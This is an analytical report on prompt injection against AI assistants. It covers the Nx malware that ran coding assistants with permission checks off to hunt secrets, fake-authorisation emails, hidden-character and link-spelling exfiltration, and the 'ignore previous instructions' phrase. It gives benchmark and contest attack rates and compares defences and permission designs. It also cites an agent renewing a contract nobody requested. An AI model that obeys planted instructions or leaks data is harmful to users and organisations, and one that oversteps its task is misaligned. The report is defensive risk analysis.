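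Researchers do not all use the term "confused deputy" in the same way. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits it to cases where a logged-in user gets an agent to access something the user is not allowed to access. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries and receives them because the agent has access to the personnel database. Under that definition, a hidden instruction in a candidate's CV does not create a confused deputy, because the recruiter who runs the system is allowed to approve candidates. The narrower meaning is useful in practice because an agent that always acts with the permissions of the person asking would prevent the salary disclosure but not the CV attack.

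### Social engineering and trusted tools

Prompt injection may be familiar to security staff, since people have always talked their way past controls. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines it as a type of social engineering aimed at conversational AI. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that, like scams, the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that simple commands planted in web pages have become less effective as models have improved, and that the most effective real attacks now use deception. They reproduce an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that posed as a follow-up to a meeting about restructuring and claimed that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to send an employee's details to an outside address. When the user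 made one particular request, the email worked in half of OpenAI's tests. Filters usually miss such emails because they have to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it.

OpenAI recommends treating an agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects customers to deceive the worker sometimes, so it limits the size of the refunds. This seems sensible, and an organization can apply such controls without understanding how the deception works.

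The Decoder, a technology news site, calls the comparison with scams misleading. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan give a reason to doubt the comparison. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger, then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would do it, they write, but language models do. That claim is now too broad, since current models often resist such crude commands. Their explanation may hold up longer than the example. In a passage quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the essay (2026), they blame overconfidence, eagerness to please and the lack of an "interruption reflex" that would make a model stop when something seemed wrong.

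Attacking an assistant also differs from deceiving an employee in more concrete ways. Brodt and colleagues describe text in characters that a model reads but the screen does not display, which could not deceive an employee because they would never see it. Anyone can also set up a copy of a widely sold assistant and try different wordings in private until one works, as Adnan Khan did with a copy of Cline's project, whereas an attacker has no copy of a particular member of the finance team to practice on.

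The social engineering objection is therefore partly right. It applies to attacks that work through a plausible false statement, and the controls that protect deceived employees, such as spending limits and independent confirmation, also protect assistants. But it applies poorly to hidden commands, which an organisation can't rely on staff awareness training to stop.

The other version of the objection concerns "living off the land", the long-established practice of intruding with legitimate programs already on a machine, partly because security software trusts them. *Living Off the LLM* (2025) extends the idea to language models. In Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* (2025), McCarty, head of research at the security company Safety, describes the Nx attack as an evolution of the practice.

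This description fits an intruder who is already running code on the machine. It does not fit an attack that starts and ends with an email, where the assistant is the sender's only foothold. Coding assistants also differ from the trusted programs intruders usually exploit because they sometimes refuse an intruder's instructions.

### The Nx attack

Nx is a tool for building and testing large software projects, with about six million installations a week. In August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of it that stole passwords and keys from developers' computers. Most of the attack was conventional, but part of the theft relied on prompting the developers' own AI assistants.

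The Nx attack began with a flaw in one of the project's automated jobs on GitHub. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, Nx's own account, that the job checked the titles of proposed code changes and pasted each one into a command line without cleaning it. An attacker proposed a change with shell commands in its title, and the job ran them. The title went straight to the computer's command interpreter without involving a model, whereas in the Cline attack six months later, the hostile title went into a model's prompt.

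The commands stole a token that allowed changes to the project. The attacker used it to run Nx's publishing job with a substitute script, which sent out the token for publishing Nx on npm. The attacker then deleted the branches and job records that showed what had happened, and began publishing on the evening of 26 August.

Snyk's *Weaponizing AI Coding Agents for Malware* (2025) reports an estimate that Claude Code had generated the flawed job, which a contributor had added five days earlier. If so, an AI assistant accidentally helped create an ordinary bug, which is a different problem from an outsider redirecting an assistant.

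Strumpflohner says the malicious versions were available for four hours, while Snyk says about five hours and 20 minutes. Snyk's timeline explains most of the gap. The registry removed the packages a little over four hours after the first appeared, and the longer figure matches the time until Nx revoked its organisation's access.

When a developer installed one of these versions, a script ran automatically. Without using AI, it collected the developer's GitHub and npm tokens and environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. It then looked for three command-line assistants, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found any, it started them with their permission checks switched off and prompted them to list files likely to be valuable. The script then read the listed files and uploaded everything to a new public repository in the developer's GitHub account.

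The attackers used the assistant to make a list of files. Their malware was already running under the developer's account and could generally open the same files as the assistant. The prompt spared them from writing a search program and let the search adapt to each machine, but it gave them little or no additional access.

### How much the assistants contributed

The fullest count is in *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, which the cloud security company Wiz published the following week using data on more than a thousand of the over 1,700 affected users. About half of the victims had at least one of the three assistants, but many attempts to use them failed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received. Default limits on which folders Gemini could use stopped almost a quarter of its runs. Some assistants had no working login or no credit. Others searched only the folder that contained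 Nx and listed 14 or 15 harmless files.

According to Wiz, the AI step extracted data in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files it produced contained fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets (passwords, keys and tokens that still worked), while the attack as a whole leaked more than 2,000.

GitGuardian (2025), a company that searches public code for leaked secrets, published its own figures within days of the attack.

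| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the count | Data from over 1,000 victims | 1,079 repositories that contained secrets |
| Victims with an AI assistant | About 50% | 33% |
| AI step produced a result | About 250 cases in which files leaked | 95 of 366 targeted systems, which wrote the list |
| That result as a share of the whole sample | Under 25% | About 9% |
| Distinct secrets leaked in all | Over 2,000 | 2,349, of which about half were still valid |
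| Valid secrets from the AI step | Under 100 | No figure |

GitGuardian and Wiz broadly agree on the total number of secrets. Both also report that the AI step worked about a quarter of the time, but their rates probably have different denominators. GitGuardian's 95 out of 366 is 26% of the machines where the malware tried to use an assistant. Wiz's "under a quarter of cases" appears to be a share of all victims, including the half with no assistant, because 250 is a little under a quarter of its sample. If so, the step produced some files on nearly half of the machines in Wiz's sample that had an assistant.

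That leaves a disagreement between roughly 25% and 9% of all victims. Timing may explain part of it, since GitGuardian worked from repositories that appeared in roughly the first 15 hours and Wiz had another week. The two companies may also have defined an installed assistant differently. Neither describes its method in enough detail to explain the difference. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), an earlier post, said only that the AI activity had succeeded "in hundreds of cases", which fits Wiz's later figure but doesn't show how little those cases yielded.

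McCarty approached the question differently and reran the attackers' prompts himself. He examined 11 of the 19 malicious packages and found four versions of the prompt, published over about two hours. Wiz reported at least three, and gave the second version's wording for a release in which McCarty found the third. The share of his runs that succeeded varied from none to all:

| Version of the prompt | Claude | Gemini |
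|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 100% |
| Second | 100% | 50% |
| Third | 20% | 0% |
| Fourth | 50% | 50% |

These percentages come from one researcher's handful of runs on a single Mac, so they can't serve as estimates for the victims. They do show how much a change of wording or model could matter. The second version claimed to be part of an authorised security test. Wiz associates that claim with refusals among the victims, but Claude complied every time McCarty tried it. Differences in the victims' software or settings could explain the discrepancy.

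McCarty's file counts are also a poor measure of what an attacker gains. One run listed 408,000 files with "potential credentials", but these were mostly text files of the requested types. Wiz's count of working secrets is a much better measure.

By Wiz's figures, the prompt contributed less than 5% of the secrets. This understates its share, because Wiz counted only valid secrets for the AI step. GitGuardian counted just over 1,100 valid secrets in all, so the share could be as high as 9%. Either way, the attack would have been nearly as damaging without the assistants.

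The later damage makes the AI assistants' part look even smaller, because it relied on GitHub tokens that the malware had stolen directly, without using a model. From 28 August, someone used those tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz counted over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, and GitGuardian counted 10,767 repositories containing 82,901 secrets.

The prompt made the attack more flexible and perhaps more likely to avoid security software that looks for known malicious code. But the attack also depended on a program that might not be installed, might be out of credit, might be confined to one folder or might refuse the request. McCarty suspects that the attackers were still testing their prompts on real victims. More careful attackers using today's more capable assistants might do better, so the low yield in 2025 is weak evidence about future attacks.

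Someone has already repeated the method. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, a compromised release of an editor extension for the security scanner Trivy used local AI coding agents to collect and send out sensitive information. OSV's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) records that a further release refined the malicious code. Attacks that combine malicious prompts with conventional malware may be common. Liu and colleagues cite a Snyk study of downloadable skills (instruction files that extend what an agent can do), in which 91% of the skills confirmed as malicious combined prompt injection with traditional malware.

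### What defenders could see

The Nx attack left plenty of evidence. The malicious packages lacked the signed record of origin that Nx's genuine releases carried, so the maintainers knew the packages had not come from their own publishing system. On an infected computer, the malware created a file listing the paths it had found and changed the terminal's startup settings so that each new window shut the machine down. Installing a package also triggered unusual calls to GitHub, and a public repository with a recognisable name then appeared in the victim's account.

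The AI step left the list of files and, if a company kept a command history, a record of an assistant starting with its permission checks off right after a package installation. The rest was ordinary evidence of malware, which a team that knew nothing about language models could have found.

When Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations that the attack had affected, the vast majority said they had not heard of it. The repositories that held the evidence were often in developers' own GitHub accounts, outside the logs that their employers monitored. Nx posted warnings in those repositories, but the warnings did not reach the people responsible for security. GitHub took the repositories down after about eight hours, which protected the victims but also hid the evidence from later searches.

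The delay mattered because removing the repositories did not cancel the stolen tokens. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens still worked on the morning of 28 August, a day after the removal, and the exposure of private repositories began that afternoon.

An attack made only of text would leave much less evidence, with no malicious package and no change to the startup settings. Investigators would have the hostile text and a record of what the assistant did after reading it, so David C advises organisations to consider logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. He also recommends investigating failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to find wording that works, and the early failures may be the only warning.

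## How often attempts are made and how often they succeed

The likelihood of a loss depends on how many hostile texts reach an assistant in a year and what share of them achieve the attacker's aim. Researchers and AI companies have measured success rates many times, though nearly always in tests. Hardly anyone has measured the number of attempts. A company can therefore have a precise success rate and still not know whether to expect an incident every month or every ten years.

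### Test results for current models

A success rate means little unless the reader knows who attacked, how many tries they had and what counted as success. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI security company, covers models from many companies. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI models. It keeps the attacks that work against several models and replays them against new ones.

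In September 2026, Anthropic reported a version of its indirect injection test with 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios. In the scenarios, an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen. The attacks are meant to make the agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data, destroying data or making an unintended payment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety document published with the model, reports that attackers succeeded 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 1.0% of the time with 15. The 15-attempt rate varied widely by kind of work, from 4.1% for agents operating a screen to 0.3% for coding and zero for other tool use. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%.

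Google has since caught up, and its Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon now have the lowest rates on the tracker, at 2.3% and 2.5% within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Anthropic's models are close behind. Models with published weights can do far worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL has a rate of 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%. A company that picks such a model to keep its data on its own computers may face an attack success rate up to 40 times higher, unless it adds its own protection.

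These percentages depend heavily on the version of the test. In July, The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. By September, the test had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model. The tracker now refers to version 2.0 of the benchmark, so Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% does not show that Argon is easier to attack than Fable 5.1.

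OpenAI's results are harder to compare. *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (The Space Lab, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a 20.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts on the summer version of Gray Swan's test, but OpenAI has released several newer models since. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites OpenAI's own October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which show 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, or failure rates of about one in 10,000 and one in 35. The indirect figure is the relevant one for an assistant that reads outside mail or web pages.

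OpenAI's 2.87% failure rate and Gemini 4 Argon's 2.3% come from different tests, so it would be a mistake to compare them when making a purchasing decision. A robustness score alone also doesn't show how persistent the attacker was or what harm counted as success.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model against a fixed set of attacks tends to understate the risk from a determined attacker, because developers can train a new model against known attacks or similar ones, and a real attacker can watch an attempt fail and try something else. Anthropic warns that fixed sets "can provide a false sense of security".

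Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily make it harder to hijack. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They attacked a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated tools, then retrained one copy on 7,132 successful attacks from one tool and another copy on 4,282 from the other. The copy trained on more attacks did worse against three unfamiliar attacks. The most effective of these hijacked it in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

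The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks. Their test was small, and they chose 40 tasks in which simple attacks had already worked, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four setups. A vendor's claim to have tested a product against thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence unless the vendor can show that the attacks differed in technique.

Anthropic also tests its models against Shade, an attack tool from Gray Swan that improves with practice. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on the same scenarios against newer ones, making 200 attempts at each scenario. An attempt succeeded if the model followed the planted instruction. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and at least one worked in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A stronger version of Shade, trained longer and on more varied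 attacks, succeeded in 56.87% of attempts and at least once in 38 scenarios. On Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 for coding was 0.3% after 15 attempts.

Much of this gap comes from a filter in Fable 5.1 that passes requests resembling hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every success by the stronger version of Shade came from a response by Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The fixed benchmark did not reveal this weakness, since Opus 4.8 failed there only once in 1,653 runs. Shade may also have an advantage against Opus 4.8 because it trained on earlier Claude models.

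An organisation that buys Fable 5.1 therefore also relies partly on Opus 4.8. So does one that buys the newer Fable 5.2, which still falls back to Opus 4.8 when necessary, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

A published rate can also become outdated within months. In June, Digital Applied (2026) quoted Anthropic's figure of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding. Anthropic's September figure for the same product was 9.70%, mostly because the tests now included the fallback. Against the stronger version of Shade, the figure was 86.87%. By September, a risk register entry based on the June figure would have been too low by a factor of more than 20.

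Anthropic calls the Shade tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers do not know the details of the system they are attacking and risk detection with each attempt. This argument is fair for a company's private instructions and documents, but weaker for the product itself, which attackers can practise on in private. A determined attacker's true success rate is probably between the fixed benchmark's and Shade's, a range from under 1% to more than half.

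### Contests with prizes

Public contests add human ingenuity, and prize money gives the attackers a reason to try hard. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports $300,000 in prizes for the version that opened in October.

In a contest from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. Gray Swan counted each message as an attempt and recorded 157,308 successes, or 2.8%. The rate ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The overall rate is close to the 2% that Damianakis and Psounis reported for distinct entries in two injection competitions, but this contest covered AI hazards in general, so its successes will include jailbreaks that did not hijack anyone's access, not only injections.

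The distribution of successes may be more useful than the average over all participants, which is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker can do. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, ever succeeded, and they averaged 133 successes each. Contestants also have no reason to hide, whereas a thief may stop after a few attempts to avoid attention.

### How much defences change the rate

The results so far mostly describe models, but the software around a model can change the success rate just as much. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) found this in a comparison of ways to protect agents that help run computer networks.

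The researchers wrote 80 attacks and planted them in documents such as tickets, logs and chat messages. Half were crude orders to ignore policy, and half were plausible claims, such as a fake approval from a manager. They tried each attack once against each of three small open models, for a total of 240 attempts. An attack succeeded if the agent's final action was unsafe, which usually meant changing the network's configuration without approval. They also included ten legitimate configuration changes, because a defence that blocks everything would look perfect in a test made only of attacks.

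| Defence | Crude attacks that succeeded | Plausible attacks that succeeded | All attacks | Approved changes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 97.5% | 82.5% | 100% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.4% | 37.8% | 25.6% | 100% |
| The same, with a reminder after the untrusted text | 10.8% | 32.5% | 21.7% | Not tested |
| Markers around the untrusted text | 8.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% | Not tested |
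| Second check by the same model | 5.0% | 15.0% | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Allowlist that leaves out the configuration tool | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Safety instructions helped a lot on average, but their effect depended on the model. With the same instructions, attacks succeeded 3.75% of the time against Llama3.1-8B and 63.75% against Qwen2.5-7B. A company that relies on such instructions should therefore retest them whenever its vendor changes the model.

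The allowlist stopped all configuration changes, including authorised ones. The 12 attacks that still succeeded made the agent look up the internal network's layout, which the allowlist permitted.

The policy gate is an ordinary program that compares each proposed change with an approval record the attacker cannot edit. It blocked all 240 attempts, but this follows almost directly from the test's design, since none of the attacks had a genuine approval on record. The gate enforced its rules, but an attacker who could falsify the approval record would get past it. The result is also statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 1.6% for attackers.

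The 82.5% figure for undefended agents is a poor guide to products that use today's leading models, because all three models in the test were small and old. The ranking of the defences is more likely to hold for those products than the percentages are.

Anthropic's browser tests use a more realistic product. Professional testers developed attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on newer models, making ten attempts in each of 110 scenarios. A program checked whether each injection succeeded. Without added safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 worked. With a filter on incoming text and a separate check on outgoing actions, none worked. That is a strong result, but with zero breaches in 110 scenarios, the statistical method used for the policy gate shows that the true rate could still be as high as about 3% of scenarios.

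A defense can also reduce successful attacks while preventing the agent from doing useful work. The Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH researchers compared their own training method, PIPETTE, with PromptGuard, a detection tool that discards any document it flags. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked slightly more than PIPETTE, but the agent finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. PIPETTE kept the average success rate of off-the-shelf attacks below 0.5%. Help Net Security notes that attackers who revised their text over around 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks.

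### What repeated attempts do to the odds

If each of an attacker's attempts succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a success rate of 1%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. If a better model cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts raises it back to about 63%.

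Attempts are often not independent, so one failure can change the odds that the next attempt succeeds. Suppose a hostile email has a 1% success rate because it always works on one assistant in 100 and never on the other 99. A company that uses one of these assistants and receives the email 100 times has a 1% chance of a loss, compared with 63% if the attempts were independent. The average number of successes is one either way, but a company with the vulnerable assistant suffers all 100.

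Anthropic's tests show a milder version of this. The table compares how many scenarios attackers breached with how many they would have breached if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Success rate per attempt | Expected breaches if independent | Actual breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, coding, with injection filter | 200 | 2.05% | 39 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
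| Opus 5, coding, with injection filter | 200 | 0.39% | 22 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, operating a screen, no injection filter | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Fable 5.1, browser, no added safeguards | 10 | 2.64% | 26 of 110 | 10 of 110 |

In the first coding test, 200 attempts produced no successes in more than half of the scenarios, and the success rate in the rest averaged about 4.6%. All five successes against Opus 5 on screen tasks came from a single scenario. Results were even more uneven in an older example, where VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a screen succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts.

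The formula overstates the chance of at least one success when some systems are much more vulnerable than others. A company can't tell from a published average how vulnerable its own assistant is, so testing that assistant with its actual instructions and tools is more useful than a more precise benchmark of other systems.

Other kinds of dependence increase the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure becomes more likely to succeed, so the formula can also understate the risk. Many companies use the same few models, so wording that works against one company may work against many. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise every agent that summarises it. An insurer or a group with many subsidiaries should worry about this more than a single company does, because it could incur all its losses in the same week.

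### Attempts against live systems

There is much less evidence about how many attempts are made. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reported that in 2025 attackers put malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

CrowdStrike's count of 90 affected organisations is a useful sign that such attacks happen outside laboratories, but it doesn't measure the number of attempts. The announcement doesn't give the number of organisations CrowdStrike was watching, which would be needed to calculate a rate, or the share of prompts that worked or the resulting losses. CrowdStrike sells defences against these attacks and has a commercial reason to emphasise them, although it also sees real intrusions that most researchers don't.

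Some of the 90 may be victims of the Nx attack of August 2025, which also used prompts to search for valuable files. CrowdStrike names no campaign, so the overlap is plausible but unconfirmed. If Nx accounts for most of the 90, the figure mainly reflects one attack on one day and is of little use for estimating how many separate campaigns a company should expect in a year.

The same announcement includes a figure that is easy to misuse in a risk assessment, an 89% increase in activity by "AI-enabled adversaries". This refers to attackers who use AI in their own work, so attacks on companies' assistants may have risen by more or less.

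In August, CrowdStrike (2026) published findings from the first half of the year, but the announcement includes no new count of organisations hit by malicious prompts. It mentions abuse of companies' language models, including a campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. That volume looks more like someone using stolen access to run a model at another's expense than like prompt injection. CrowdStrike also found that security leads triggered by AI agents grew 2.5 times as fast as those triggered by people, but some of that growth may come from companies using more agents, so it is not a measure of attacks.

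Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler, another security vendor, found websites with hidden text intended to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. So some people are already planting instructions for agents on the open web, but the existence of these pages doesn't establish how often a company's agent will visit one.

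Attempts are hard to count partly because an attempt can be defined in different ways. One email sent to a thousand companies could count as one campaign or a thousand attempts. If an assistant reads the same email three times, the attacker has had three chances. For a company's own estimate, the most useful unit is probably each time its assistant reads a hostile text, because the success rates in most tests are per reading.

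### The missing loss data

Nobody appears to have published a dataset that links attempts, successes and losses for deployed assistants. It would need to cover how many assistants with privileged access are in use, how often they read outside text, how much of that text is hostile, and how much loss each success causes. Insurers and banks have records like this for older risks, such as car accidents and card fraud. The Nx attack provides a rare success rate from live systems, which was about a quarter by GitGuardian's count. That rate applies only to attackers who were already running code on the machine.

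The number of attempts is unknown, and learning it can matter more than any improvement in the tests. Suppose an assistant reads 50,000 outside emails a year and hostile ones succeed 1% of the time. If one email in 10,000 is hostile, the assistant reads five of them, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 5%. If one in 100 is hostile, it reads 500, and the chance is over 99%. Both shares are invented, and the public evidence can't rule out either.

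For now, a company would do better to enter a range rather than a single percentage in its risk register, and to record the assumed number of attempts separately from the success rate so that it can later replace that assumption with its own data. Searching a few months of stored emails and documents for planted instructions would give a minimum count of attempts, though it would miss many that rely on a plausible lie.

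An absence of known incidents is weaker evidence that a system is secure than it seems. If successful attempts occurred at random, at an average of three a year, about one year in 20 would still have none. Companies also can't count successful attempts they don't notice.

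## How permissions set the size of the loss

An attacker who redirects an assistant can do only what the assistant's access allows. David C therefore advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do if given the assistant's tools directly. A more resistant model makes that outcome less likely but does not reduce the damage it would cause.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes the exposure in three ways. The reachable surface is everything the assistant can read, change or contact. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible when the company's controls are working. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the assistant can do before someone else has to make an independent decision.

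The most the accounts-payable assistant can do is prepare a payment for the clerk to release. If the company lets it release payments under $1,000 itself to save the clerk time, the maximum loss becomes $1,000 multiplied by the number of payments it can release before anyone notices. The company therefore needs to limit the total as well as each payment.

Human approval limits only the step that follows it. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that reads customers' cases and drafts replies for a person to send. If the agent has already read a sensitive record, refusing to send the draft does not undo that, and the information may still get out another way.

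Companies can also underestimate an assistant's reach if they count only its direct permissions. Cline's assistant could not publish software, but it shared a cache with a job that could. More generally, an agent in a locked-down container may still be able to start automated jobs that hold production passwords and can deploy code (Goel, 2026, *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*).

### Why combinations matter

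An assistant is open to data theft if it can see private data, read untrusted content and send information out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that the danger comes from combining the three, because the untrusted content supplies the attacker's instructions and the outward channel delivers the data. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

Two tools that are safe separately can therefore be unsafe together, and a single tool can be unsafe if it has all the abilities an attack needs. Willison's example of such a tool is GitHub's official connector for AI agents, which could read public issues that anyone can post, read private code, and publish proposed changes. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws in their own products by blocking the route through which data could leave. They can't do this for a customer who connects tools from several suppliers.

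Closing the channel is also difficult. Anthropic let Claude's web-reading tool open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search, or found on a page it had already opened. Willison recounts that the researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has opened.

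OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached most ChatGPT accounts from June 2026, restricts outgoing network requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI acknowledges that text planted by an attacker can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the setting reduces functionality and isn't meant for everyone.

Willison's test covers only data theft. The accounts-payable assistant would probably pass because it has no tool for sending messages, even though it can prepare a payment to a fraudster. An agent might also pass even if an outsider could get it to delete a database.

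Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) fills this gap by widening the last condition. Under the rule, an agent should do no more than two of the following in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and make changes or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, usually by a person who approves its actions.

The accounts-payable assistant does all three, so Meta's rule requires the clerk. To avoid that requirement, the company would have to restrict the assistant. It could accept email only from known suppliers, though this fails if someone breaks into a supplier's mailbox. It could block the assistant's access to contracts and the finance system, but then the assistant couldn't match invoices. Or it could let the assistant only report its findings and have the clerk enter every payment, which brings back most of the work.

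In *Prompt injection*, Willison welcomed the rule but objected to a diagram that marked an agent as safe if it could read untrusted text and change things but had no sensitive access. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that "sensitive" covers any system that matters, so such an agent could only alter something like an isolated test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The rule holds under Ayzenberg's definition, but anyone applying it must decide which systems matter and might overlook one like Cline's public issue tracker.

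The rule has other gaps, some of which Meta lists. It doesn't stop an agent from giving a false answer to someone who then acts on it, and it doesn't replace limits on excessive permissions. It also doesn't depend on the amount of money involved, so an assistant that can prepare one $500 payment gets the same result as one that can release the whole payroll.

### Whose authority the assistant uses

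An assistant's reach also depends on whose permissions it uses. If it runs with its user's permissions, a successful injection can reach whatever that user can, which is a lot if the user is a finance director. The attacker's actions may then appear in the logs under the director's name, even though the director knew nothing about them.

A shared service account usually has more access than any one user of the assistant, because it needs enough to serve all of them. Goel describes a company-wide coding assistant that can read all of the company's private source code. Without any system malfunctioning, a developer who has no access to a particular project can ask the assistant for that project's contents, and so can an outsider who has stolen the developer's login.

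One remedy is an on-behalf-of token, a credential that limits the assistant to the permissions of the person asking. The company then has to manage many more tokens, and some tasks fail because the user lacks a permission that the assistant used to supply. The token also would not stop the doctored CV from working, because the recruiter is allowed to approve candidates.

Some of an assistant's authority comes from the machine it runs on. Goel calls this ambient authority. If someone has stored a cloud password in the machine's settings, every command the assistant runs can use it, whether or not the task needs it. Nobody decided to give the assistant cloud access, so a list of its official tools would not include it.

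Goel tested an agent built on GPT-5.1, running each scenario ten times without protection and ten times with it. The agent exposed secrets stored in the machine's settings in all ten unprotected runs. When the secrets were removed, it exposed none and still completed every task. In a separate scenario with instructions planted in project files, a content filter reduced unsafe runs only from nine to five out of ten and added about 140 times as much running time as removing the secrets had.

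Ten runs are too few to estimate failure rates precisely, since even zero failures in ten is compatible with a true rate of about a quarter. The contrast is still plausible, because an agent can't leak a password it doesn't have, while a filter has to recognise each new wording.

### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

David C recommends a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If a company wouldn't let a stranger use a tool, it shouldn't let an assistant use that tool while reading a stranger's email. When the context contains text from several people, the rule only makes sense if the least trusted person's privileges set the limit.

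Following this literally would stop the accounts-payable assistant as soon as it opened its first invoice, because a supplier has no right to look up contracts or prepare payments. The company could split the work instead. An assistant with no other access would read the email and fill in the supplier's name, invoice number and amount. An ordinary program would check these details against the contract and take the bank account from the supplier's existing record.

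The form would then have no field for the fraudster's claim about a new account. The amount would still come from the fraudster, so the program would also have to compare it with the contract. This arrangement is less flexible, because a person would have to handle genuine changes of bank account and any invoice too unusual for the form.

Limits on an agent's permissions are easier to enforce when the agent has its own identity. OpenAI recommends giving each agent an identity separate from any employee's, along with short-lived credentials for one task and one system. A company that does this can suspend an agent without locking out an employee, and can trace an action to both the agent and the person who requested the work. A separate identity doesn't reduce the damage if the agent keeps the same broad permissions.

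Irreversible actions should require separate approval. OpenAI gives the hypothetical example of an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it to continue its work. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do.

People do not reliably refuse dangerous permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding assistant. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

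The testers had no data of their own at risk and might have been more careful at work, but in ordinary use people also approve 97% of Claude's permission requests, while they reject 39% of the plans it presents. Permission requests and plans differ in more than frequency, but the gap suggests that people examine occasional, substantial decisions more closely than frequent, small ones. A company may get more protection by asking the clerk to confirm each new bank account than by asking them to approve every payment.

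### A budget for risk

Permissions usually apply to one action at a time, so an assistant can do a lot of harm through a series of permitted actions. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) describes planted text that makes an agent restart a service repeatedly. Each restart is within the agent's permissions, but together they keep the service down.

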